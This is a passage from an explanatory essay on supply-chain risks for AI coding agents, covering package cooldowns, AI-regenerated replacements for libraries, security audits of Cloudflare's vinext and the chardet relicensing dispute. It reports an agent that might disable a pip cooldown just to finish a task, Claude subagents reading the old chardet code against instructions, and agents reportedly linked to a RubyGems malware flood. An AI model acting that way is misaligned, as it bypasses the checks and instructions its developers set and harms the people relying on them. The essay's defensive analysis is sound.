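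It is unclear how many victims of these attacks were coding agents, because registries can't distinguish installs by agents from installs by people. Someone who installs a package once, at a random time in a year when it is compromised for three hours, has only about a 1 in 2,900 chance of getting the malicious version (3 of 8,760 hours). A busy build server that fetches the newest version every few minutes is almost certain to get it. Agents fall in between, but they install packages often, and usually on a developer's computer, which holds many credentials to steal. Some attackers specifically target AI coding tools. A malicious release of the package `jscrambler` in July collected these tools' configuration files along with cloud credentials, according to SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026).

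Agents may have carried out one attack themselves. In May 2026, RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, suspended new accounts after a flood of malicious packages. According to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026), researchers believe OpenAI's agents were responsible.

### Waiting a week

The usual protection against short-lived malicious releases is a cooldown, which blocks installation of a new release until it has been public for a set number of days. By then, somebody has probably found any malware and the registry has removed it. Even a one-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM, `telnyx` and axios.

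A cooldown also delays security fixes. Suppose the shop uses version 11.2.0 of a cache package, and its agent installs updates at ten every morning.

- On 1 June at nine, an attacker publishes version 11.2.1 with malware in it, and npm removes it at noon. Without a cooldown, the agent installs it at ten and the attacker gets the shop's keys. With a seven-day cooldown, the agent stays on 11.2.0, and by 8 June there is no 11.2.1 to install.
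- On 20 June at nine, the real maintainers publish version 11.2.2, which fixes a vulnerability. Without a cooldown, the shop has the fix an hour later. With the cooldown, it stays vulnerable until 27 June.

Which of these matters more depends on how likely each kind of attack is. Say that either one would cost the shop $100,000. Without a cooldown, it has a 1 in 500 chance each year of installing a malicious release, and the cooldown would prevent 90% of those cases. The yearly benefit is

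1/500 × 0.9 × $100,000 = $180.

Say also that its packages get ten security fixes a year, and that on each day of delay there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that somebody exploits the flaw. The yearly cost of waiting is

10 × 7 × 1/100,000 × $100,000 = $70.

With these invented numbers, the cooldown is worth having. It wouldn't be if the daily chance of an exploit were above about 1 in 39,000. The chance is certainly higher than that for a flaw that attackers are already using, so the shop shouldn't wait a week to install such a fix.

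Dependabot and Renovate, two bots that propose updates to a project, skip the cooldown for security updates by default, according to PyPI. If eight of the ten fixes in the example come with an advisory and skip the wait, the yearly cost falls from $70 to $14.

Most package managers have added cooldowns since September 2025. Willison, drawing on a review by Andrew Nesbitt, lists the version in which each first supported a waiting period of a set length.

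| Package manager | Version | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm (JavaScript) | 10.16, September 2025 | `minimumReleaseAge` |
| Yarn (JavaScript) | 4.10.0, September 2025 | `npmMinimalAgeGate` |
| Bun (JavaScript) | 1.3, October 2025 | `minimumReleaseAge` |
| Deno (JavaScript) | 2.6, December 2025 | `--minimum-dependency-age` |
| uv (Python) | 0.9.17, December 2025 | `exclude-newer` |
| npm (JavaScript) | 11.10.0, February 2026 | `min-release-age` |
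| pip (Python) | 26.1, April 2026 | `--uploaded-prior-to` |

Few projects had turned on cooldowns by the spring. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, looked at 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted its cooldown in the feature's first ten months. Of the general delays they set, 64.3% were seven days. Another project had written `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, so its cooldown did nothing.

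A lock file keeps a project on the exact versions it already has, so the project won't automatically install a malicious new release. LiteLLM says that users of its official Docker image were safe because the image specified its package versions. But a lock file doesn't help when an agent adds a package for the first time, because the project has no existing version to keep.

### Objections to waiting

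Sharma and colleagues object that cooldowns make stale dependencies worse, since a project keeps running the old version for several more days. For most projects, an extra week would hardly matter. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that Java projects without Dependabot took a median of 110.6 days to adopt a security release. Projects that had set up Dependabot's regular version updates took 10.4 days, so a seven-day wait could add a lot to their delay. Those projects may also have been better maintained in other ways, so Dependabot probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Attackers breached Equifax about two months after the Struts fix was released, so a one-week cooldown would have made no difference there.

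However, Dependabot exempts a security update from the cooldown only after someone has published an advisory, and maintainers often release the fix earlier. Until the advisory appears, the cooldown delays the fix like any other release. Meanwhile, attackers can read the changed code to work out the flaw, and they may be getting faster at this with the help of AI.

Cooldowns work partly because other people install new releases first. LiteLLM's malware, for example, was discovered because it crashed somebody's computer. If everyone waited a week, a malicious release might be discovered a week later. But security companies reduce this risk by scanning new releases without waiting for victims, and outsiders detected the axios malware within about 40 minutes.

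Waiting also doesn't protect against malware that stays hidden. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had been publishing since August 2023. *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that another package, `indexed-btree`, had millions of downloads before npm removed it, and that its malicious code was kept out of the install scripts, where scanners often look. If cooldowns become common, more attackers will presumably program their malware to do nothing for the first week or two.

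Finally, an agent can turn off a cooldown, in pip's case by adding `--uploaded-prior-to=P0D` to the command. This is useful for an urgent fix, but an agent might also do it just to finish a task when the cooldown blocks the version it tried to install. A company that relies on cooldowns should enforce them somewhere the agent can't change, such as a hook or the company's own copy of the registry.

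A hook like YUL would also need a different rule to work with a cooldown. YUL requires the latest release, but a cooldown blocks each release for its first week, so an agent subject to both could not install a package updated within the past week. The hook could instead require the newest release that is at least seven days old, and allow a newer one only if it fixes a published vulnerability. In August, that rule would have prevented the shop from installing `keyv` 6.0.0, and the shop would not have had to rely on a version from the model's memory.

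## Can generated code do the job of a library?

Cooldowns and hooks make it safer to install a package, but the web shop may not need the package at all. An agent could delete a cache library and write local code to replace the small part that the shop uses. Singla and Davis propose this kind of regeneration, and in July 2026 they reported 180 attempts at it.

### Regeneration, vendoring and removing unused code

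Regeneration replaces the package with newly written code. Three older ways to carry less of a package, or to control it better, all keep at least some of the original:

- Vendoring keeps a copy of the original code, usually all of it, inside the project.
- Tree shaking takes place when a build tool prepares a program for release. The tool leaves out functions that the program can never reach. The package stays in the manifest, and the developers still have to install and update it.
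- Debloating deletes unneeded code from a package the project has adopted, and keeps the rest.

Some packages can be removed without a replacement. *Rethinking Software Supply Chains in the Age of Generative Systems* (Singla, 2026), a master's thesis that covers the same experiment in more detail, cites a study of server-side JavaScript in which 13.8% of direct dependencies were unnecessary. An agent should check for unused packages first, since deleting one requires no new code.

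A complete substitute for Lodash would have to match all 306 of its exports (the functions and values a package makes available) on every possible input. Singla and Davis ask for much less. Their replacement has to match the package only on the behaviour that one project exercises. Singla's thesis gives this as a formula. For a project R, a package D and its replacement D′, the replacement is correct if

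B(R, D, i) = B(R, D′, i) for every input i in I,

where B is the project's observable behaviour and I is the set of inputs that the project's tests and other checks exercise.

The formula's weak point is I, because the tests may not include everything the project does in real use. Suppose the shop replaces a library that formats prices. Its tests use dollars and euros, which both have two decimal places, but some customers pay in yen, which has none. A replacement that always prints two decimals would satisfy the formula but show wrong prices to customers who pay in yen. Singla and Davis define the behaviour more broadly, to include the calls, settings and execution paths through which the project uses the package. This definition is closer to what a developer wants, but the experiment could only measure the behaviour with checks.

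### Nine packages, 180 replacements

Singla and Davis chose nine popular JavaScript packages, from the tiny `nanoid` to the 4-megabyte `zod`, and 20 public projects that used each one. For each pairing of package and project, they gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, the project, its tests and the package's source code. They prompted it to implement only what the project needed. The agent first found every place where the project's own code imported the package, then ran the tests and recorded the results. It then wrote local replacements, changed the imports and reran the tests, making repairs when tests failed.

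The projects passed 64,634 checks before the replacements and still passed 64,477 of them (99.8%) afterwards. In 166 of the 180 cases, every check that had passed before still passed.

| Package | What it does | Perfect replacements | Newly failed checks | Share of exports used | Replacement lines that the tests ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `nanoid` | makes random identifiers | 20 of 20 | 0 of 2,118 | 27.0% | 85.7% |
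| `zod` | checks the structure of data | 20 of 20 | 0 of 7,993 | 1.7% | 28.5% |
| `chalk` | colours text in a terminal | 19 of 20 | 1 of 4,716 | 7.8% | 35.3% |
| `change-case` | converts names such as `userId` to `user_id` | 19 of 20 | 37 of 20,917 | 2.9% | 92.5% |
| `semver` | compares version numbers | 18 of 20 | 2 of 5,111 | 21.9% | 25.5% |
| `postcss` | transforms style sheets | 18 of 20 | 3 of 2,292 | 4.0% | 72.6% |
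| `axios` | requests data over the internet | 18 of 20 | 4 of 7,513 | 19.4% | 54.0% |
| `express` | runs a web server | 18 of 20 | 6 of 1,170 | 29.1% | 44.1% |
| `lodash` | general utilities | 16 of 20 | 104 of 12,804 | 6.3% | 40.8% |

On average, the projects used 6.9% of the packages' exports. Singla and Davis calculated this by dividing the average number of exports in the replacements, 5.6, by the average in the originals, 82.1. The result depends mostly on `zod` and `lodash`, which have 542 of the nine packages' 739 exports. The plain average of the nine percentages is also low, at about 13%.

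The number of exports is also a poor guide to how much code an agent has to write. The `postcss` replacements had an average of one export, out of the original's 25, but contained 56 kilobytes of code, more than half the size of the original. The `lodash` replacements averaged 26 kilobytes, compared with 1,150 for the original. Some replacements also required changes throughout the project. Replacing `zod` meant editing 23 files on average, compared with about two for `chalk`.

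### How much the passing tests prove

The 99.8% is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the checks probably had little to do with the replaced package. One project, a set of JavaScript style rules, supplied 18,285 checks, 28% of the total. It used `change-case` to convert names, and nearly all of its tests would presumably pass even if that conversion broke. Four other `change-case` projects had only one check each. The share of perfect replacements, 92%, is more informative.

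A replacement that passes every test may still have flaws. Singla found that the projects' tests ran an average of 25.5% of the lines in the `semver` replacements, leaving about three-quarters of the code unrun. Either the projects don't need those lines and the agent wrote too much, or they do need them and the lines are untested. The 20 perfect results for `zod` are similarly weak evidence, because the tests covered only 28.5% of the lines.

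The agent could also see the tests and had instructions to keep working until they passed, so its code may fit the tests better than the project's real needs. Singla also used 16,015 narrower tests, which covered only the functions each project called. The replacements failed 33 of these, and 172 of the 180 replacements passed all of their tests. This is better evidence because these tests do run the relevant code, though they still cover only the inputs that a person or model thought of.

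As a control, researchers could swap in a deliberately broken replacement and count how many of the original 64,634 checks fail. If a project's tests still pass when its version comparisons return random answers, then passing with the agent's code is very weak evidence that the code works.

The selection of projects also favoured regeneration. Each project had to build without trouble and pass its own tests, and Singla preferred projects that made limited use of the package. Many other projects have few tests or use `lodash` in hundreds of places. A replacement counted as a success if the project's own runtime code no longer imported the package, so a development tool or another dependency could still bring it in, including any malicious release.

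On the other hand, the agent used one fixed, untuned prompt, and Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's best model, so a newer one would probably do better on the same task. The 14 imperfect replacements are also the less worrying ones, because the tests exposed them and a developer who sees a failure can keep the package.

### Why some replacements failed

A table in Singla's thesis lists likely causes for only a small part of the failures. The projects that appear in both the table and the main results account for 13 of the 157 failed checks. The table also includes six projects that passed every check in the main results, so it may be partly based on other attempts.

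The biggest gap concerns `lodash`. Of its 104 failures, 92 occurred in one project, `documentation`, which lost almost half of its passing tests, and eight more occurred in another, `yo`. Since 16 of the 20 replacements were perfect, the total doesn't show that agents do badly with `lodash` in general. The table gives no cause for the failures in either project.

The causes that Singla does give are still instructive, because in most of them the agent handled the common case and missed an unusual one:

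- `lodash` can make a deep copy of an object, meaning a copy of everything inside it as well. The agent's version worked for ordinary lists and objects but not for some special types, or for objects that contain themselves. A simple copying function would follow such a loop until the program crashed.
- `semver` normally excludes test releases from a range. Version 2.0.0-beta is numerically above 1.2.0, but the range `>=1.2.0` does not accept it unless the range itself mentions a test release. The agent's version compared the numbers and accepted it.
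- `express` recognizes an error handler by its number of parameters. Singla names this as one of the details a replacement may have missed.
- In a project that used `axios`, a test intercepted outgoing requests. The replacement sent them by another route, so the test never saw them.

The last failure may be harmless to users, since the requests themselves could have been fine. The `lodash` and `semver` failures involve odd cases more typical of those a mature package handles. Users have reported such cases for years, and maintainers have dealt with them one at a time. An agent with the source code could find many of them, but it can easily misjudge which ones the project needs.

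### Changing two characters in nanoid

One of the successful replacements shows how a later edit can go wrong. The project `webc` used `nanoid` only to make default identifiers, so the agent replaced it with a function of about ten lines. The function uses the same 64 characters as `nanoid` (the letters, the digits, `-` and `_`) in the same order. It gets 21 random bytes and uses each one to choose a character with `bytes[i] & 63`.

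A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and `& 63` keeps only its last six bits, which gives a number from 0 to 63. Each character corresponds to exactly four of the 256 possible bytes, so all characters are equally likely. Each one carries six random bits, and the whole identifier carries

21 × 6 = 126 bits.

This is correct. But suppose a developer later asks for identifiers without `-` and `_`, because customers have trouble reading those characters out over the phone. That leaves 62 characters in the alphabet. If the agent leaves `& 63` in place, the numbers 62 and 63 have no matching character, and JavaScript inserts the word "undefined" into about half of the identifiers. A test that checks the identifiers' length would soon reveal the error.

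The obvious repair is `bytes[i] % 62`, the remainder after division by 62. Now every number has a character, but 256 is not a multiple of 62:

256 = 4 × 62 + 8.

The first eight characters of the alphabet therefore correspond to five byte values each and the other 54 to four, so each of those eight appears 25% more often than each of the others. The biased version would still pass an ordinary test, which would check that the identifier has 21 characters, that they all belong to the alphabet, and perhaps that a thousand identifiers are all different.

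A test has to count characters to find the bias. In 1,000 identifiers, each of the favoured characters would appear about 410 times and each of the others about 328 times. Throwing away any byte from 248 to 255 and drawing another fixes this, because it leaves four bytes for each character. The original package has a function for custom alphabets, `customAlphabet`, that avoids the bias, but the agent left it out because `webc` didn't use it.

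The mistake would do little harm here. If all 62 characters were equally likely, the identifier would have 125.0 bits of entropy, and the bias reduces that by only 0.1. But the same tests would pass if the agent replaced the secure random bytes with JavaScript's `Math.random()`, whose output an attacker may be able to predict. If the shop used the identifiers in password-reset links, an attacker who predicted one could get into a customer's account.

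### Testing against the original

A stronger way to test a replacement is to run it and the original on the same inputs and compare the results. This is called differential testing, and it doesn't require anyone to work out the right answers beforehand. For example, YAML, a format for configuration files, lets users write an empty value as `null`, as `~`, or as nothing. A tester can give all three forms to both parsers and check that the outputs match.

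Ding and Stevens (2026), in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, used this method to build zerodep, a collection of 44 Python modules. Most imitate a popular package, and each is a single file that imports only the standard library. A developer wrote the specification for each module, and a model, usually Claude or one of OpenAI's o-series, wrote the code. In a separate session, a model wrote tests from the specification without seeing the code, so that errors in the code wouldn't carry over into the tests. The developers then compared the module with the original package and returned any failures to the model for a limited number of repairs.

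All 44 modules pass their tests against the originals, but this isn't a success rate because only modules that passed were accepted. The effort involved is better evidence of what models can do. The 14 simplest modules usually took one to three rounds and about ten minutes each. The 13 largest, at more than 800 lines each, took over an hour, and a person always had to help design them.

One of the modules would suit a Python version of the web shop. It offers the same kinds of cache as the package `cachetools`, including caches whose entries expire, and runs at nearly the same speed.

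Differential testing also has limits. It covers only the inputs in the test, so it would have exposed the `lodash` problem with self-containing objects only if someone had included such an object. It also counts the original's bugs as correct behavior. And it can't directly compare two identifier generators, because their outputs are supposed to differ, so the test has to compare statistics such as the character counts above. Still, Singla and Davis's agents had access to the original, and comparing it with the replacement on a few thousand generated inputs would have taken little effort. Singla and Davis recommend this kind of testing for future work.

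### Speed and compiled code

Ding and Stevens also compared running times. Of the 44 modules, 19 were more than twice as fast as the original, 11 were within a factor of two either way, and 6 were less than half as fast. For the other 8, the result depended on the operation. So about two-thirds of the modules took no more than twice the original's time.

A model's plain Python can run faster than an established package because it does less. General-purpose packages often have plug-ins, layers of settings and intermediate steps that a narrow version can skip. The generated module for reading JSON files with comments was 75 to 115 times as fast as the original, and the HTTP client was 18 to 32 times as fast. The YAML module was six to seven times as fast, but PyYAML has an optional compiled parser, and a project that uses that parser might see no gain.

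The replacements lost badly where the original relies on compiled code, usually written in C:

| Task | Original package | How many times slower the Python replacement was |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding data in the protobuf format | Google's `protobuf` | 6 to 72 |
| Reading and writing PNG images | Pillow | 7 to 45 |
| AES encryption | PyCryptodome | 300 to 17,000 |

These tasks repeat a small calculation for every byte or pixel, and standard Python adds overhead each time. The `protobuf` replacement ran 12 to 20 times faster when Ding and Stevens used PyPy, a version of Python that compiles code as it runs, so the algorithm wasn't the main problem.

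They avoided the slow encryption by having the module call OpenSSL, a program already installed on most servers. In their tests, this was 1.5 to 8 times as fast as PyCryptodome. The module then still depends on third-party software, but the manifest doesn't list it.

An agent can often tell in advance which side of this line a package falls on by checking whether it includes compiled code. The difference in speed would be decisive for a web shop that resizes thousands of product photos, but even a replacement ten times slower would hardly matter for one that reads a small configuration file at startup.

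### Why the specification matters

In another test, Ding and Stevens checked generated modules against tests that people had written and that the models had not seen. The results varied enormously:

| Module | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|
| YAML parser | 67 of 67 |
| Reader for `.env` settings files | 53 of 56 |
| Markdown converter | 80 of 110 |
| Retrying failed operations | 7 of 36 |
| File locks | 0 of 13 |

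YAML has a detailed public standard, but for retries and file locks, the specification left parameter names and types up to the model, and its choices differed from those of the test writers. The hidden tests for 33 of 40 modules could not import the code properly because they used names missing from the specification.

Ding and Stevens conclude that the completeness of the specification strongly predicts success, and that improving it helped more than switching to a stronger model. The explanation is convincing, but it partly follows from how they defined success. A retry function that works perfectly will fail a test that calls it by another name. The low scores therefore show that the modules were not drop-in replacements, but the code may still work. The models may also have known YAML and `.env` files better to begin with, because both are very common.

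When an agent regenerates part of a package inside an existing project, the project's own calls supply much of the specification, because they fix the names, the parameters and some of the expected results. This may be one reason Singla and Davis's agents did so well. The calls don't supply rules such as "every character must be equally likely", so a developer has to write those down or have the agent look for them in the package's documentation.

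A fixed specification also helped with reviews. When models reviewed a module without one, they made 19 to 34 comments, many suggesting new behaviour. Following those suggestions made the module less compatible with the original. When each comment had to refer to a clause of the specification, the models made only four or five, and compatibility did not decrease.

### Rebuilding whole libraries

Replacing a package completely is much harder than replacing the part that one project uses. *Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, December 2024) is a benchmark that tests complete replacement, using 54 Python libraries with the code inside their functions deleted. An agent receives the remaining code, the documentation and the tests, and has to write the missing code. It may run the tests any number of times and search the web, but it may not open the original repository.

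The models of 2024 failed most of the tests. Without feedback from the tests, the best model passed about 6% of them across all libraries. With feedback, the best result on the 16 easiest libraries was 29.3%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It passed 179 of the 215 tests for `cachetools` but none of the 851 for Jinja, which fills in templates for web pages. Feedback sometimes led to fewer passes. On one library, the model passed 108 tests with its first draft and 16 after trying to correct its mistakes.

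Results have improved a great deal since then. Wizwand's *software engineering* page, which collects published benchmark results, listed a best score of 88.2 on the 16 easier libraries in June 2026. In January, OpenHands (2026), which makes an open coding agent, reported that GPT-5.2 Codex worked twice as long as Claude Opus 4.5 on Commit0 and succeeded much more often. By the spring, Claude and GPT models were both ahead of the rest, according to Michelini and Neubig's *The OpenHands Index*.

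Commit0 gives agents the function headers, so it doesn't show whether they can design a library, as *ProgramBench* (2026) points out. That matters less for regeneration, where the project's calls to the library already determine most of the design. A bigger concern is that the libraries are public, so models have probably seen their source code in training. Commit0 also gives every agent the same documents, so it can't show which parts of a specification help. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) studies that question using five Python libraries.

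*SWE-AGI* (2026) tests models on writing programs in MoonBit, a young language with little existing code, which makes copying from memory harder. Working from a specification, Claude Opus 4.6 took 12.5 hours to write an HTML parser of about 10,600 lines that passed all 8,221 tests. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had passed 56.5%. But on the JavaScript specification, Opus 4.6 passed only 372 of 618 tests (60.2%). So by early 2026, a model could rebuild some large, well-specified libraries completely, but not others.

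### Rebuilding a package to remove malware

Two research systems, HARP and Lexo, regenerate a whole package to protect against malware that stays inactive until some condition is met, such as a certain date or the hundredth call. A cooldown doesn't stop such malware, and ordinary tests may never trigger it.

The newer system, described in *Lexo* (2025), uses the package's source code to generate inputs, runs the package on them and records its behaviour. A language model then writes a new version that behaves the same way. If none of the inputs triggered the malware, the record contains no trace of it for the model to reproduce. On average, the whole process takes 30 minutes and costs less than $0.10.

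The method can't distinguish a rare attack from a rare but legitimate feature, because it leaves out both when no recorded input triggers them. If a calendar package has a special rule for 29 February and no recorded input uses that date, the new version may lose the rule. Recording more inputs would reduce that risk but raise the chance that one of them triggers the malware, which someone would then have to notice among the recorded results.

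## What does a project take on when it keeps its own version?

A replacement can pass every test when an agent writes it and still contain a flaw that somebody discovers two years later. What happens next depends on whether other people use the same code.

### The same flaw in shared and private code

Next.js, a popular framework for building websites in JavaScript, had a flaw in how it handled WebSockets, which are connections that stay open between a browser and a server. According to *Next.js WebSocket Upgrade SSRF (CVE-2026-44578)* (NewMaxx, 2026), an attacker could exploit it without logging in. The attack makes a company's server send requests for the attacker, and these may reach internal systems that outsiders can't contact directly.

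On 6 May 2026, a Next.js maintainer published an advisory about the flaw, one of twelve that day. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the repaired versions for customers as 15.5.16 and 16.2.5. Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites, and the firewall rules it had written for earlier flaws already covered part of the new batch. A thirteenth advisory followed a day later because one repair was incomplete, so NewMaxx recommends 15.5.18 or 16.2.6.

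A company that used Next.js didn't have to discover any of this itself. `npm audit` could check the company's installed version against the advisory, and a bot like Dependabot could propose the update.

Suppose the web shop's agent had written its own WebSocket code and made the same mistake. No other company runs that code, so outsiders have little reason to examine it. `npm audit` checks package names and version numbers, and this code has neither, so it misses the mistake. Scanners that search the code itself for risky patterns might catch it, but if they don't, an attacker may be the first to find it.

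The shared package is safer only if its users install the updates, and many don't. Ding and Stevens cite a 2018 study by Kula and colleagues in which 81% of projects kept outdated dependencies, even after security advisories. Attackers can also learn from an advisory where to look, and NewMaxx notes that a working demonstration of the Next.js attack is public. An attacker can try it on every site that runs the framework, whereas an attack on the shop's private code works only on the shop. A company that never updates may therefore be worse off with the shared package.

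### Flaws that travel with copied code

Python's standard interpreter normally includes a vendored copy of libexpat, a library that reads XML files. When libexpat's maintainers fix a flaw, that copy stays vulnerable until Python's developers update it.

Python's developers at least know they have the copy. In a smaller project, somebody may have pasted in a file years ago and renamed it, so the flaw can last as long as the project does. This could affect a lot of software, since Ding and Stevens cite research by Jahanshahi and colleagues (2025) showing that copying between open-source projects is far more common than people assumed.

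A flaw is even harder to trace if an agent has rewritten the code. In Singla and Davis's regeneration experiment, the agent could read the package's source while writing the replacement, so it might have reproduced a flaw that nobody had noticed. When an advisory about such a flaw appears, the project's manifest no longer lists the package. A search for copied text could find a vendored file but would probably miss a rewrite.

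A project can reduce this risk by recording, in each replacement, the package and version it came from. An agent could then check the local code for flaws reported in that package's new advisories. Ding and Stevens do something similar in zerodep, their collection of generated Python modules. Each module has a version number, and the command `zerodep update` fetches newer versions. Fixes can then reach users again, but only because the generated code has become another shared library.

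### Cloudflare's replacement for Next.js

Old figures are a poor guide to how often agents write insecure code. Ding and Stevens cite a 2022 study by Pearce and colleagues in which about 40% of the programs that GitHub's Copilot wrote for high-risk scenarios were vulnerable. Copilot then suggested code without running it, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can test their own work. A framework that Claude wrote in February 2026 is more informative because several security teams examined it, but one project isn't enough to estimate a general rate.

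*How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes vinext, a replacement for Next.js that covers 94% of the functions and settings Next.js 16 offers developers. Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, directed the project, and Claude wrote almost every line in more than 800 sessions that cost about $1,100. The code had to pass over 1,700 ordinary tests and 380 browser tests, some of them taken from Next.js. Faulkner says the job suited AI because Next.js has extensive documentation and thousands of tests, and because Vite, an existing build tool, could do much of the work.

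Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) reports what happened when this security company set its own AI system to work on the code overnight. The system returned 45 findings, and a researcher confirmed 24 of them, including four critical and seven high-severity ones. The four critical findings all concern data from different requests getting mixed up, so they are closer to one mistake in four places than to four separate mistakes. Three of the flaws show what the tests had missed:

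- **Sessions.** A server switches between requests while it waits for data. On Cloudflare's own platform, vinext kept the details of the current request in a place that all requests shared. If Alice's request had to wait, Bob's could overwrite those details, and Alice's would then continue with Bob's login cookie. The tests sent only one request at a time.
- **Caching.** To decide whether it already had an answer, vinext compared the address, the type of request and its contents, but not the login details. Alice's profile could therefore go to Bob, who had asked for the same address. Next.js avoids this with a rule that its documentation doesn't mention, and Hacktron says the rule grew out of failures in real use.
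- **Encoded addresses.** In a web address, `%25` stands for a percent sign and `%61` for the letter a. An attacker could ask for `/%2561dmin`, which vinext decoded to `/%61dmin` before checking whether the page required a login. The check looked for addresses beginning with `/admin` and found no match. Then vinext decoded the address again, got `/admin`, and served the page.

The web shop could easily make the caching mistake itself. Its thirty-line cache is safe for exchange rates, which are the same for every customer. If a developer later uses it for order histories and identifies each entry only by its address, one customer could see another's orders, and the original tests would still pass.

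Vercel, the company behind Next.js, also examined vinext. Its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, posting as rauchg, announced seven confirmed vulnerabilities, two of them critical. *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, March 2026) described another audit, in which thousands of agents worked for 24 hours and found a critical way around the login. All three groups stood to gain from reporting flaws, since Vercel competes with Cloudflare and the other two sell tools that check code. But Hacktron published commands that demonstrate the flaws, and the problems it reported were fixed.

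Cloudflare had warned users from the start. In the announcement, Faulkner called vinext experimental, said it had not handled heavy traffic, and advised caution in production. But Faulkner also called it a drop-in replacement and reported that customers were already using it in production, including the team behind a US government site that was still in beta. A reader could reasonably have taken that as encouragement.

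Mature frameworks have such flaws too. TBPN Digest's *vercel vs replit vs cloudflare* (2025) reports that in March 2025, a critical flaw in Next.js let attackers skip the login check. Hacktron says that first versions written by people are just as fragile, so vinext's flaws may come more from its code being new than from AI having written it. A project that replaces a mature library with generated code still takes on new code, and it usually won't have three outside teams checking it within weeks.

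### A database with 282 passing tests

SQLite is a small database built into many programs. *building sqlite with a small swarm* describes how a developer had Claude, Codex and Gemini write a similar one in Rust. The models wrote about 19,000 lines of code, which passed all 282 tests, but they had also written the tests.

A reader soon found an error in how the new database handles NULL, the marker for an unknown value. If a query appends the text "hello" to NULL, the result should also be NULL, because the complete text is unknown. The new database returned "NULLhello". An error like this could print the word NULL on a shop's address label when a customer leaves a field blank.

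Running the same query in SQLite would have revealed the error immediately. The developer had not run SQLite's official tests because they were certain the program would fail them. That is reasonable for an experiment, but it means the 282 passing tests don't show whether the program could replace SQLite.

Other rewrites have involved much more checking. When Jarred Sumner had the JavaScript runtime Bun rewritten from Zig into Rust, the process included trial runs and adversarial review, in which reviewers try to find faults. Willison calls it an extremely sophisticated piece of engineering. A developer who asks an agent to remove one package is unlikely to check the work as thoroughly.

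### Changes from outside

Code can also stop working correctly when nobody has touched it. Mexico, for example, abolished daylight saving time in most of the country in 2022. Volunteers record such changes in a public time-zone database, which operating systems and libraries use. If an agent had written Mexico's old rules directly into the shop's code, summer sales due to end at midnight would have ended an hour early ever since.

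Security rules change as well. Browsers accept a website only if it has a valid certificate, and since March 2026 new certificates can last at most 200 days, down from 398. A homemade script that renews the certificate once a year would leave the shop with an expired certificate for months. A maintained renewal program normally checks the expiry date, and its developers follow the rule changes.

An agent could fix either problem in minutes, but somebody has to notice it first. A library's maintainers usually do this for all of its users, who then only have to update. Code that imitates other software takes the most work to maintain when that software keeps changing. Cloudflare had already experienced this with OpenNext, an earlier project that adapts the output of Next.js to other companies' servers. Faulkner writes that correcting for unpredictable changes between versions took a lot of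 work. Now vinext's developers have to follow changes in how Next.js behaves, and they should check each new Next.js advisory for mistakes that vinext might share. Code that pads text to a certain length doesn't need this kind of upkeep, because the rule never changes.

### Who owns a rewrite?

When an agent reads a package and writes its own version, the original's copyright may also apply to the new code. Most packages on npm have permissive licences such as MIT, which allow almost any use as long as copies keep the copyright notice. Copyleft licences are stricter. The LGPL, for instance, lets anyone use and change a library, but anyone who distributes a changed version must use the same licence.

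The best-known dispute concerns chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that kept it out of Python's standard library. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. In early March 2026, he released version 7 under the MIT licence, after Claude had rewritten the library in five days.

Pilgrim objected that a modified version must keep the LGPL, and that a "complete rewrite" doesn't count when its makers know the original so well. The traditional way to avoid this objection is a clean room, in which one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes the new code. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) gives the example of Compaq, which recreated the basic software of IBM's PC this way in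 1982.

In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard concedes that the rewrite was not a true clean room. Blanchard wrote the requirements after more than a decade of working on the old code. Claude had learned chardet in training and could describe much of its design from memory, with some mistakes. Blanchard told Claude not to look at the old code, but some of its subagents (helper agents that Claude starts for parts of a task) read a 567-line file anyway, two days after the new detection code was finished.

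Blanchard argues that the result matters, not the process. The average similarity between versions 6 and 7 was 0.04%, as measured by JPlag, a program that detects plagiarism even when someone has renamed the variables. Most earlier releases had been more than 80% similar to the one before. The design also changed. The old program ran dozens of detectors in parallel and chose the result with the highest confidence score, while the new one passes the text through twelve stages that narrow down the possibilities.

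Corbet (2026) points out in *The relicensing of chardet* that a translation of chardet into Lisp would also get a low similarity score, though most people would agree that it derives from the original. The changed design is therefore better evidence of independence than the 0.04% score. Under a test US courts have used since 1992, a judge sets aside what copyright doesn't protect, such as general ideas and standard techniques, and compares the rest. Richard Fontana, who helped write the current LGPL, said that nobody had identified any protected material from the old versions in the new one, and that he saw no basis for requiring it to use the LGPL.

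Blanchard probably has the better argument, but no court had ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite when he made it. He later replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which imposes no conditions, partly to avoid the question of whether anyone can hold copyright in AI-written code.

Regenerated code will often be harder to defend legally than the chardet rewrite, because the agent has the original in front of it and has to imitate its behaviour. The `nanoid` replacement, for example, kept the package's 64 characters in the same order, although any order would have worked. That is too little copying to worry about, and `nanoid` has an MIT licence anyway. But if an agent copies a substantial part of an MIT package and leaves out the copyright notice, the project violates even that lenient licence.

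Blanchard's experience also suggests that instructions aren't enough. When the dispute began, Blanchard wrote that the rewrite had started with no access to the old source tree. Everything the agents had read became known only later, from the transcripts. A company that wants to defend a rewrite should block access to the original and keep the transcripts. For a copyleft package, it may be cheaper to keep using the package and follow its licence.

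### Less code to attack

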